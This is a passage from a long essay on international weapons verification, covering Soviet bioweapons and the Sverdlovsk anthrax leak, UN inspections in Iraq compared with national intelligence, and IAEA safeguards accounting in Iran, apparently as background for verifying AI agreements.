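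Soviet leaders may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. In the late 1960s the US government ran a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a secret biological programme. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake" because it may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never really ended their programme. It is hard to say how much the campaign mattered, because the Soviet documents remain classified and the former Biopreparat staff who later talked lacked the clearance to know how the leadership made its decisions.

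### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow, began to die of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Posters warned residents not to buy uninspected meat, officials burned meat at road checkpoints, and police shot stray dogs. The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital records.

The explanation was believable because anthrax had occurred among livestock in the region since before the 1917 revolution. Soviet journals published it in 1980, and in 1988 Soviet physicians presented it in the United States. They described 96 cases, 79 of them from eating infected meat, and 64 deaths. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had been pressing Moscow to let independent scientists into the city, thought they had made a plausible case but wanted more evidence.

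He got it after the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes two visits to the city in 1992 and 1993. Russian pathologists still had notes from 42 autopsies they had carried out during the outbreak, which showed that the victims had inhaled the anthrax. The team also obtained a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to compensate their families. They checked it against gravestones and hospital lists, and interviewed survivors and victims' relatives to find out where each person had been in early April. They confirmed 66 deaths from anthrax and 11 survivors.

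The team then mapped where 66 of these patients had probably been during the day. Sixty of the locations were in a strip about four kilometres long that ran from Compound 19, a military microbiology site, to the southern edge of the city. Contaminated meat would probably not have produced cases clustered so narrowly by where people worked. Sheep and cattle had also died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

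The cases of five army reservists helped establish the date of the release. They lived and worked outside the affected area but had attended daytime classes at a base next to Compound 19, and the classes began on Monday 2 April. Weather records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day but rarely in that direction for the rest of the month. The first people and animals fell ill two to three days after 2 April. Meselson and colleagues concluded that a plume of anthrax spores had escaped from Compound 19 on that date. They estimated that the spores weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram.

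They could not establish what the compound had been doing or what had gone wrong. Kanatjan Alibekov (better known as Ken Alibek), a former deputy head of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. He didn't work at the site, so his account is second-hand.

### What Western governments knew

American intelligence agencies concluded fairly early that Compound 19 in Sverdlovsk had leaked anthrax, and they were right on this main point. When British and West German newspapers reported the epidemic, analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring of 1979. According to the National Security Archive, they found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound and learned that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city.

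But the agencies could not prove a leak, and proof would not have settled the legal question, because the convention allows vaccine research. Officials at the compound later told Russian reporters they had been working on a better anthrax vaccine. When the United States asked Moscow for an explanation in 1980, Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The Soviet Union would have vetoed a complaint to the Security Council. Western governments also learned very little from Sverdlovsk about the dozens of supposedly civilian institutes elsewhere.

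Western governments learned about the programme mainly from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late 1989 and described work on a strain of plague that resisted antibiotics. Alibek left for the West in 1992 and later described plans to load anthrax and smallpox onto long-range missiles. Also in 1992, President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the anthrax outbreak there, admitted that the Soviet programme had violated the convention. Zilinskas writes that senior officials under Vladimir Putin have gone back to claiming that it was purely defensive.

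*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) counts Biopreparat as a violation that the convention failed to detect. Although this is true, the convention had left detection to its members' intelligence services, which missed most of the programme for about seventeen years. They had satellites, intercepts and a well-founded suspicion about one site, but a pharmaceutical institute looks much the same in satellite images whatever its staff are growing.

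### Visits that stopped at the military gates

Pasechnik's information allowed Britain and the United States to ask specific questions. After they privately pressed Mikhail Gorbachev, their experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. The hosts kept them out of some laboratories, supposedly because of quarantine rules, and obstructed their examination of a chamber built to test explosive releases of germs. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, a member of the technical staff mentioned work on smallpox, and senior officials contradicted him or her. The visitors left convinced that they had seen an offensive programme, though their hosts admitted nothing.

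Russia, Britain and the United States formalised the visits in September 1992. Russia and the two Western states were to inspect each other's civilian sites first and military sites later, and each side visited some of the other's civilian sites in 1993 and 1994. Russia then refused access to its military biological sites, and the process ended. David Kelly, a British weapons inspector, considers it a dramatic failure in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). Russia would not fully account for the Soviet programme or for the activities it had inherited. The upheaval in Moscow also limited how hard Britain and the United States could press, though Kelly doubts that any investigation would have been possible in calmer years.

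The military institutes were still closed to outsiders when Zilinskas wrote in 2016. He thought parts of the old programme continued and might become the basis of a new one. Leitenberg and Zilinskas have called the situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory", because outsiders don't know what happens in the institutes.

### The protocol and the American secrets of 2001

Meanwhile, the members of the convention had started to consider a verification system covering all of them. In September 1991 they set up an expert group to look for workable technical measures to determine whether a state held germs of types and in quantities that had no peaceful justification. The group first met in the spring of 1992. From 1995 a second group, under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, negotiated a legally binding protocol. The final draft would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes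 and certain other laboratories and plants. A new organisation would have visited a selection of declared sites and could have investigated suspected violations.

The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002) reports that most delegations knew Washington was critical of the text, but few had expected it to reject the whole negotiation too. American officials argued that visits would not catch a determined cheat, because a weapons laboratory could pass as a legitimate one. They also thought visits would endanger secrets from American biodefence work and drug companies.

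Supporters of the protocol replied that American demands had helped weaken the draft. Many American allies thought it was the best text they could get. Rissanen adds that some of the measures President Bush offered as an alternative, including investigations of suspected violations, were already in the draft. The investigations he proposed would have covered suspicious outbreaks but not suspicious facilities, and would have left the accused government in control of the area.

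Still, the two American objections were compatible. A foreign inspector might learn a company's production method without learning whether the military was also using it. But the American position offered no better way to test an accusation. In November 2001 John Bolton, a senior State Department official, accused six countries of running secret biological programmes. Iran, Iraq and Libya denied it, and the convention gave other members no means of finding out who was right.

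China, Cuba, Iran, Libya and Pakistan had also resisted moving to Tóth's compromise text earlier in the year, and became keen to resume negotiations only after the United States had walked out. In December, the American delegation demanded an end to the negotiating group's mandate less than two hours before a conference to review the treaty was due to close. The delegates could agree only to adjourn for a year.

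By then the *New York Times* had revealed, on 4 September 2001, three secret American biodefence projects. In them, the government had built and tested a model of a Soviet anthrax bomblet, assembled a mock germ factory, and planned to reproduce a genetically modified Russian anthrax strain. The Defense Department said the work was defensive and therefore legal, but some experts thought it broke the treaty. Diplomats told Rissanen that the United States had left the projects out of its yearly reports to the UN. Nobody has shown that the projects were part of a weapons programme, but a foreign government that discovered a secret bomblet would have had good reason to suspect one.

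Weeks later someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five of them died. The FBI traced the spores to a flask at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and concluded that Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher there, had sent the letters. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores coming from the flask but did not prove it on its own. Periodic visits by inspectors would probably not have stopped one employee from taking a tiny amount of powder.

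The American government investigated its own laboratory and paid the widow of the first victim $2.5 million. It also paid several million dollars to another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom investigators had wrongly suspected for years. The families in Sverdlovsk waited thirteen years for compensation from a successor government.

### Still no inspectors in 2026

Members of the convention did not put verification back on their agenda until 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the treaty. By the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But the group works by consensus, so the agreed paragraphs bind no government unless all of them accept the whole report. Delegates will have five working days to finish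 the report at the last session, which is due to open on 7 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

If adopted, the draft would set up a body to advise on science, another to promote cooperation, and a further working group to discuss compliance and verification, but it would not create an inspectorate. Iran and Russia have objected to the draft in recent sessions. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that the United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the passages on verification.

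That was awkward for a government whose president had promised a year earlier to lead on verification. On 23 September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel (2025) argued in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that AI could not fill the gap in the treaty by itself, but that diplomats should use the sudden American interest.

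The administration published no plan. It held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025, and the flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first question for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments complete their yearly reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reports that he mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI. When the working group's August 2026 session opened, the only new working paper was from Iran.

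### Whether inspectors would have caught Biopreparat

Fluegel reports that some specialists now believe no one can truly verify a ban on biological weapons, because the same equipment and processes make medicines and weapons. The American consultants of 1946 made much the same objection to inspecting nuclear plants, but it is stronger for biology. A nuclear inspector can look for a missing 8 kilograms of plutonium, while someone with a single vial of anthrax can grow more within days. The Sverdlovsk leak probably released less than a gram of anthrax, and it killed at least 66 people.

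Biopreparat had dozens of sites, explosion chambers for testing germ weapons, and more production capacity than it needed for its medicines. The visitors of 1991 recognised a weapons programme within days, even though their hosts obstructed them, but they also had Pasechnik's information, which an ordinary inspector in 1980 would have lacked. Still, inspectors who could return to the same institutes year after year would probably have strongly suspected a weapons programme well before 1989. Proving it would have been much harder, since the most incriminating evidence was likely to be at military sites that Moscow kept closed even after Yeltsin had admitted to the programme.

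Inspectors would have had their best chance to expose the programme at Sverdlovsk in April 1979. With a right to enter the city, they would have needed autopsy results, the victims' addresses and workplaces, and the weather records. Meselson's team used that material to solve the case thirteen years later, without any legal powers. An international team could probably have done so within weeks, and would have disproved the story about contaminated meat while Soviet officials were still telling it.

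The Soviet Union probably would not have signed a treaty that gave foreigners a right to inspect. It resisted intrusive inspection of its weapons until the late 1980s, so the realistic alternative in 1972 may have been no ban at all. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, gives the convention much of the credit for biological weapons spreading less widely than many people feared. Today's most likely violations would also be harder for inspectors to detect than Biopreparat was. A few people altering a virus in a legitimate laboratory would need no test range or oversized factory, and their colleagues might be the only ones able to notice.

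## Iraq, 1991–2003: UN inspectors and national intelligence

International inspectors never assessed Biopreparat, so the Soviet case can only suggest how well they might have done. In Iraq, international inspectors and national intelligence services studied the same weapons programmes for twelve years. After the American-led invasion of 2003, a team of more than a thousand people searched the country and established fairly reliably whether the inspectors or the intelligence services had been right.

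### A bomb programme beside the inspected buildings

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and during the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research centre, where they checked the uranium Iraq had declared and found it in order. In 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had spent years trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. According to the *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, a history of the reforms that followed, some of the secret work had taken place in buildings next to the ones the agency was inspecting.

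The inspectors could have done better, but the main weakness was that safeguards then mostly covered declared material. The conventional view was that the IAEA had no legal authority to look for anything else, a view that the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* calls ill-founded.

National intelligence services had missed most of the programme too. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the bombing began in January 1991, according to a study the US Air Force commissioned after the war, and inspectors later found more than twenty.

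The IAEA and its members spent five years reconsidering the safeguards system. As *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* explains, they concluded that the agency had to be able to detect undeclared material and activities as well as the diversion of declared material. This led to the Additional Protocol, which more than 140 states have since brought into force. But a government with something to hide can refuse it and face only suspicion.

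### How UNSCOM worked

The inspectors who exposed the nuclear programme got their powers from the ceasefire. Security Council resolution 687 of April 1991 required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear work, and the Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) for everything else. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that Iraq had 15 days to declare all these weapons and missiles. Economic sanctions would continue until Iraq complied with the resolution.

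UNSCOM's inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq without notice, copy any document, interview people, take samples out of the country and fly their own aircraft. A veteran of the IAEA's Iraq team told PNNL, an American national laboratory, that these were "dream conditions for verification". The commission was small and improvised. It began with about a dozen officers in New York and had just over 60 staff by 1998, more than 40 of them on loan from governments. Most of its inspectors took part in only one or two missions.

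UNSCOM nevertheless oversaw the destruction of far more of Iraq's chemical arsenal than the war had destroyed. UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), a history by the body that replaced UNSCOM, gives Iraq's estimate that coalition forces destroyed about 5,500 filled chemical munitions in 1991. Between then and 1994, Iraqi workers under UN supervision destroyed some 22,000 more, along with 690 tonnes of chemical agent and over 3,000 tonnes of ingredients for making it. Coalition bombing had hit none of Iraq's operational long-range Al Hussein missiles, but UNSCOM supervised the destruction of the 48 missiles that Iraq declared.

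Iraq had admitted to these weapons but withheld many others, including two-thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and its entire biological arsenal, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. It later claimed to have secretly destroyed the hidden weapons in the summer of 1991. This was largely true, but Iraq had broken the resolution by destroying them without inspectors present, and it said it had destroyed many of the records as well. Iraq had denied having these weapons, and it then had to prove that they were gone.

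Iraqi officials obstructed the inspectors in other ways. UNSCOM recorded that in June 1991 guards fired warning shots as a team chased vehicles carrying uranium enrichment equipment. Iraq refused to accept long-term monitoring until late 1993. It coached scientists before interviews and cleared documents out of declared sites before the inspectors came. The teams learned to use the evidence that remained. In 1992 inspectors at a construction company found a diagram on the director's wall showing the company's projects, including nuclear, chemical, biological and missile plants. An office telephone directory later helped them work out who reported to whom.

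### The germ factory that inspectors visited for four years

Iraq declared in April 1991 that it had no biological weapons programme. It presented its main germ weapons factory, at Al Hakam in the desert south-west of Baghdad, as a civilian plant for products such as animal feed. Inspectors first visited Al Hakam in September 1991. They were suspicious of the air defences, the bunker-like buildings and the weak commercial case for the plant, but they could not show that it had made weapons. One national laboratory tested their samples and found nothing.

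Because Al Hakam had few of the safety barriers that Western specialists would have wanted around dangerous germs, the inspectors' expertise misled them into assuming that the plant could not be producing any. Iraq had instead accepted the risk to its workers. As late as 1994, an internal inspection report concluded that Al Hakam was unsuitable for making biological weapons. CBW Events recounts that this conclusion infuriated some of the team and UNSCOM's analysts.

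UNSCOM exposed the cover story by comparing Iraq's large imports of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, with the amount that Iraqi hospitals and laboratories could have used. Iraq could not explain the difference. On 1 July 1995 it admitted producing biological agents in bulk at Al Hakam, but it still denied having put them into weapons.

Iraq disclosed the rest after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of its military industries, fled to Jordan in August 1995. It led inspectors to a large collection of hidden documents at a chicken farm and admitted that it had filled 25 missile warheads and 157 bombs with biological agents. It also named two civilian sites that had made the agents, including a vaccine plant that UNSCOM had visited repeatedly and considered legitimate. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

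The inspectors' record was mixed. They needed four years, with almost unlimited access, to expose a programme much smaller than Biopreparat, and they depended on a defector for part of it, as the British and Americans had in the Soviet case. National intelligence services had done worse. From the beginning, governments had directed inspectors to various suspected biological sites, but these did not include Al Hakam, and UNMOVIC found that none of them had been part of the programme.

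### American spying through UNSCOM

To learn how Iraq hid its weapons, UNSCOM's inspectors had good reason to eavesdrop on the security units that moved the evidence around. UNSCOM had little equipment for this, so it turned to friendly governments. In 1998 it used an American device to intercept encrypted conversations among leading Iraqi generals, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges*. The device sent the recordings to the US National Security Agency, which passed some back. But the units that hid weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so the recordings could also help the United States, which wanted to remove him.

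In January 1999 the Washington Post reported that Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, believed he had convincing evidence that inspectors had helped American eavesdropping aimed at undermining the Iraqi government (Gellman, 1999). *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) recounts that American officials acknowledged receiving intelligence from the inspections but called it a by-product of the search for weapons. They denied that it was part of a plan to overthrow Saddam.

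Two months later Gellman described a separate operation that UNSCOM had not known about. For three years, American agencies had placed agents and hidden listening equipment in the inspection teams to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The agencies used equipment that had been installed in 1996 to transmit pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. In CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether the commission had been left uninformed.

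The first operation served the commission's mandate, but the second used the commission as cover. Iraq had little reason to care about the difference. It had long accused the inspectors of spying, a convenient excuse for keeping them out of sensitive sites, and now it could point to evidence. In December 1998, after Iraq had stopped cooperating, American and British aircraft bombed the country for four days. Their targets included the security organisations that UNSCOM had been investigating.

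Iraq never let UNSCOM back in, and a year later the Security Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). UNMOVIC employed nearly all its own staff, trained them for several weeks and bought much of its own equipment and satellite imagery. Governments could give it intelligence but were to receive none in return. It also had at least two laboratories test each sample and gave Iraq a portion. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* conceded that the experts governments lent UNSCOM free of charge had often been the best available, but judged that the damage to UNSCOM's independence outweighed this benefit. The affair had helped to end UNSCOM, but no American official is known to have been penalized for it.

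### Kickbacks in the Oil-for-Food Programme

The Oil-for-Food Programme, which began in 1996 because sanctions had impoverished ordinary Iraqis, raised questions about the UN's own conduct. The money from Iraq's oil sales went through a UN-controlled account, and 0.8 per cent of it paid for the weapons inspections. The Security Council allowed Iraq to choose its own customers and suppliers, and Iraq used that freedom to demand secret payments from them.

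In 2004 Annan appointed an independent inquiry under Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. It found that Saddam's government had collected about $1.8 billion in illicit payments under a programme through which Iraq sold $64 billion of oil. CBS News reported that suppliers of humanitarian goods paid more than $1.5 billion of this. *Volcker 5.0* (2005), a commentary on the final report, counts illicit payments by 2,253 of the 3,614 suppliers and 139 of the 248 oil buyers. Iraq also favoured companies from France, Russia and China, permanent members of the Security Council that it thought more sympathetic to lifting sanctions.

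Iraq earned much more from smuggling outside the programme, about $10.9 billion by a CIA estimate that the Council on Foreign Relations cites. The UN Secretariat had little power over this trade. Council members knew about much of it, and the United States tolerated the sales to Jordan and Turkey because both were allies. Volcker blamed the Secretariat, the member states and the Council, but he argued that no nation or group of nations could match the UN's potential legitimacy (UN News, *No single nation can match UN; credibility must be restored, says Volcker*, 2005).

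Few people were punished. The inquiry concluded that Benon Sevan, the UN official who ran the programme, had corruptly received nearly $150,000. He denied it and moved to Cyprus, which did not extradite him when American prosecutors charged him in 2007. A UN procurement officer, Alexander Yakovlev, pleaded guilty in New York to fraud and money laundering, mostly over other UN contracts. American courts also imprisoned Tongsun Park, a lobbyist for Iraq, and Oscar Wyatt, a Texas oil trader. The Australian wheat exporter AWB paid the most in kickbacks, more than $220 million. A public inquiry in Australia recommended considering charges against a dozen people, but the police dropped the criminal case and only civil penalties followed.

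The inquiry published an unusually full account of the corruption, but the UN could not prosecute anyone. Annan could only ask governments to act against their own companies, and many did nothing. The Iraqis whose food and medicine had cost too much had no claim against the UN.

### What each side claimed in 2002 and 2003

Governments lost their best source of information on Iraqi weapons when the inspectors left in 1998. The US Senate's intelligence committee found in 2004 that American agencies had relied heavily on UNSCOM and had no human sources of their own inside the weapons programmes after it left. The agencies nevertheless stated their conclusions with more confidence. The CIA's public assessment, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), stated without qualification that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons. The British government published a similar dossier in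 September 2002.

Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, under threat of invasion, and they worked until 17 March 2003. According to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003), UNMOVIC made 731 inspections at 411 sites, while the IAEA made 237 at 148 locations. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team under the CIA's direction, took over the search. openDemocracy reported that the group had about 1,400 personnel, compared with UNMOVIC's 200 or so in Iraq. It could also question captured officials. Its main report appeared in 2004.

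| Subject | Washington and London before the war | UN inspectors by March 2003 | Iraq Survey Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium tubes | Parts for machines to enrich uranium (Washington) | No evidence of any purpose except rockets | Most likely for rockets |
| African uranium | Iraq had tried to buy it | Documents on a sale by Niger were forged | No evidence that Iraq sought foreign uranium after 1991 |
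| Mobile laboratories | Iraq had germ factories on wheels | None found | None found; two suspicious trailers were for making hydrogen |
| Stockpiles | Iraq had chemical and biological weapons | No significant quantities found, but old stocks still unaccounted for | None, apart from a few old munitions |

The aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were the main evidence cited for the claim that it was trying to build a nuclear bomb again. The CIA believed Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to enrich it. The US Energy Department's centrifuge specialists thought the tubes were a poor fit for centrifuges and much better suited to artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the specialists, but the CIA's view prevailed in Washington. In January 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported that the tubes were consistent with rockets and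 would not suit centrifuges unless Iraq modified them, according to UN News (2003). His inspectors had been able to visit the Iraqi workshops and read the purchasing records. The US government had the expertise to reach the right answer but handled disagreements among its agencies poorly.

The uranium claim was easier to test. Washington gave the IAEA copies of letters that appeared to record a sale by Niger, and the agency soon found obvious mistakes. One letter carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years before its date. ElBaradei told the Security Council on 7 March that the documents were not authentic. Democracy Now! (2003) quoted an American official who admitted, "We fell for it." The agency noted in its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) that a forged contract did not show that Iraq had never looked for uranium.

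The story of the mobile laboratories came mainly from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. German intelligence officers questioned him and doubted his reliability, and the CIA did not interview him before the war. Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, presented Curveball's account to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. The Los Angeles Times later reported that, three days after the speech, UNMOVIC inspectors visited the site Curveball had described and found a wall where he had said lorries drove in and out. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

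The claim about stockpiles rested partly on the inspectors' own work. UNSCOM had listed the weapons and materials Iraq could not account for, and intelligence services tended to assume that Iraq had hidden them. But Hans Blix, who had run the IAEA when it missed Iraq's nuclear programme and now headed UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that the items might exist but that nobody should assume they did (UN News, *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council*, 2003). American officials often cited Hussein Kamel's defection as proof of Iraqi deceit, but rarely mentioned that he had also told inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its weapons.

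UNMOVIC discovered 231 undeclared missile engines and 18 empty chemical rocket warheads, four of which Iraq had reported itself. It also supervised the destruction of 72 Al Samoud 2 missiles because they could fly further than 150 kilometres. Its failure to find stockpiles is more informative because it was looking and found these other violations.

The inspectors never declared Iraq free of banned weapons. Blix later wrote that his instinct in 2002 was that Iraq was still hiding some. The IAEA came closer to a firm answer. It had found no plausible sign of a revived nuclear programme and expected to be able to give the Council credible assurance, within two or three more months, that none existed. The inspectors did better than the intelligence agencies mostly because they reported how much they did not know and kept testing their suspicions against what they saw.

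The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Saddam had wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, so an empty arsenal in 2003 did not mean that the danger had gone for good. In 2014 the New York Times reported that American troops had found about 5,000 chemical munitions in Iraq between 2004 and 2011. These were decaying leftovers from before 1991, not the active arsenal that the two governments had described, but some still injured soldiers. Neither the inspectors nor the Survey Group had located most of them.

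### The inquiries and their consequences

In Britain, a committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reported in July 2004 that the government's dossier had gone to the "outer limits" of the available intelligence and had left out important warnings about its quality. The committee found no deliberate distortion and blamed the failures on collective processes. It still considered the British statement on African uranium well founded, because Britain had separate intelligence about an Iraqi visit to Niger in 1999. It was surprised that neither ministers nor the intelligence agencies had reassessed their evidence in early 2003, as UNMOVIC kept finding so little.

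The American inquiry, a presidential commission led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, reported in March 2005. It concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraqi weapons. It found that they had collected too little information, relied on bad sources and assumed from the start that Iraq was hiding something. The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, but President Bush had not authorised it to examine how his administration had used the intelligence. The Senate committee did examine this, and its majority reported in 2008 that Bush and his colleagues had made several claims the intelligence did not support.

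The personal consequences were slight. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, resigned in June 2004, citing his family, and received the Presidential Medal of Freedom that December. John Scarlett, who had overseen the drafting of the British dossier, became head of the Secret Intelligence Service with Butler's explicit support. Voters re-elected Bush in 2004 and Tony Blair's government, with a reduced majority, in 2005. Congress created the post of director of national intelligence, but mainly in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

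Iraqis suffered most of the harm from the mistake and had no vote on the decisions behind it. By the time American troops left in 2011, Iraq Body Count, a British group that compiles reports of deaths, had recorded more than 100,000 civilians killed by violence. Weapons were not the only motive for the war, and accurate intelligence might not have prevented it. By 2022 Iraq had paid $52.4 billion, through a UN commission, to the victims of its invasion of Kuwait, but no institution has required the United States or Britain to compensate Iraqis for the invasion of 2003.

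### Military threats and intelligence tips

Defenders of national power can reply that the inspectors depended on it throughout. Iraq accepted UNSCOM because it had lost a war, and UNMOVIC because American troops were gathering in the Gulf. This is largely right. In its own list of lessons, UNMOVIC called military, political and economic pressure crucial, especially from the permanent members of the Security Council, and observed that Iraq exploited every division among them. But the United States had little patience with independent inspectors, and in April 2002 it led the removal of the head of the chemical weapons inspectorate.

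However, the threat of force gave the inspectors access but provided no information about Iraq's weapons. The governments making the threat had a less accurate picture of those weapons than the inspectors did. They also controlled the timetable, and the invasion ended the IAEA's work a few months before the agency expected to finish. A threat of force can support inspections only if the government making it is willing to wait for the results.

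The argument about tips is strong for the early years, because from 1991 to 1993 UNSCOM relied largely on governments for information about where to look. American U-2 aircraft photographed sites for it, and two governments supplied satellite images that helped it trace missile parts and secret destruction sites. Companies that had supplied Iraq helped UNSCOM check Iraq's purchases. But by about 1995, inspectors knew the Iraqi programmes well enough to find their own leads.

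Tips were much less useful in 2003. The IAEA repeatedly asked governments for information it could act on, and reported receiving more towards the end, though still a limited amount. Blix told the BBC that UNMOVIC had followed up the tips it received and found something at only three sites, none of it connected with weapons of mass destruction. American officials had claimed to know much more. Either they withheld their best leads from the inspectors or, as the Survey Group's results suggest, they had no good ones.

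The inspectors' success in Iraq would be hard to repeat in other countries, because of Iraq's political position as well as the inspectors' dependence on tips. Iraq was a defeated country under sanctions, with no veto in the Security Council and no powerful ally prepared to defend it. UNMOVIC doubted that its right to go anywhere at any time would be a model for later inspections, and no permanent member of the Council has ever accepted such terms.

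## The International Atomic Energy Agency in Iran

In Iran, the IAEA has never had the sweeping powers that inspectors held in Iraq. It has relied on its ordinary powers and whatever extra access the government allowed at the time. The agency measured Iran's declared uranium carefully for years, but it missed large parts of the programme until others pointed them out. Since June 2025, it has lost track of enough highly enriched uranium for about ten bombs.

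### How inspectors keep count

Safeguards begin with what a government declares. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the agency's board. Iran must tell the agency how much nuclear material each site holds and how the site is designed, and let inspectors check both. Inspectors compare the building with its drawings because an extra pipe could let someone remove uranium unseen.

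The accounting works like a stocktake in a warehouse. Inspectors start with the amount they found last time and work out how much should be there now:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The result is rarely zero, because instruments are imperfect and some uranium sticks to the inside of pipes. Inspectors have to judge whether the gap is too large for these causes to explain. Between stocktakes they rely on seals and cameras. A broken seal shows that someone has opened a cylinder of uranium, and camera footage may show who did it, but the seal cannot prevent the cylinder from being opened.

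Inspectors also swab surfaces with cotton cloths, which laboratories search for microscopic particles of uranium. The particles show how highly the uranium was enriched, even if the rest of it is gone. In early 2023, swabs from Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, contained particles enriched to nearly 84 per cent, although Iran had declared a maximum of 60. Iran blamed an unintended fluctuation in the machines, and the agency found no stock of uranium at the higher level. The swabs could not establish whether the higher enrichment was intentional.

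### How many bombs the stock could supply

About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to about 4 per cent for most power stations and about 90 per cent for weapons. The IAEA estimates that when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, and the agency estimated the rest from operating records.

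The agency's "significant quantity" for highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so the sum is short:

440.9 kg × 0.60 = 264.5 kg of uranium-235

264.5 kg ÷ 25 kg = 10.6 significant quantities

In practice, further enrichment would leave some uranium-235 in the waste. If the waste contained 20 per cent uranium-235, Iran would have about 252 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, enough for nine bombs. Extracting more of the uranium-235 would yield enough for ten. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has also given ten as the upper figure, according to Newsday (2026).

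Most of the work of enrichment is already done by the time uranium reaches 60 per cent. Natural uranium has about 140 unwanted atoms for each atom of uranium-235, while uranium at 60 per cent has only two for every three atoms of uranium-235. Iran would still have to turn the enriched uranium gas into metal and build a working device. But because the remaining enrichment could be quick, inspectors should check such material every month under the agency's guidelines.

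### Secret plants and outside tips

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was secretly building nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. Inspectors reached Natanz the following February. The construction was not clearly a violation, because the rules Iran then followed did not require it to declare a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But the inspectors soon learned that Iran had imported uranium in 1991 without reporting it and had worked on centrifuges in secret for 18 years. Iran also kept inspectors from taking swabs at one Tehran workshop for months while it refurbished the rooms, but laboratories still found enriched uranium in the samples.

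The agency had been inspecting Iran's declared sites throughout those years, much as it had in Iraq before 1991. The exposure led Iran to accept a duty to declare new plants as soon as it decided to build them. Iran also signed the Additional Protocol and applied it voluntarily until February 2006.

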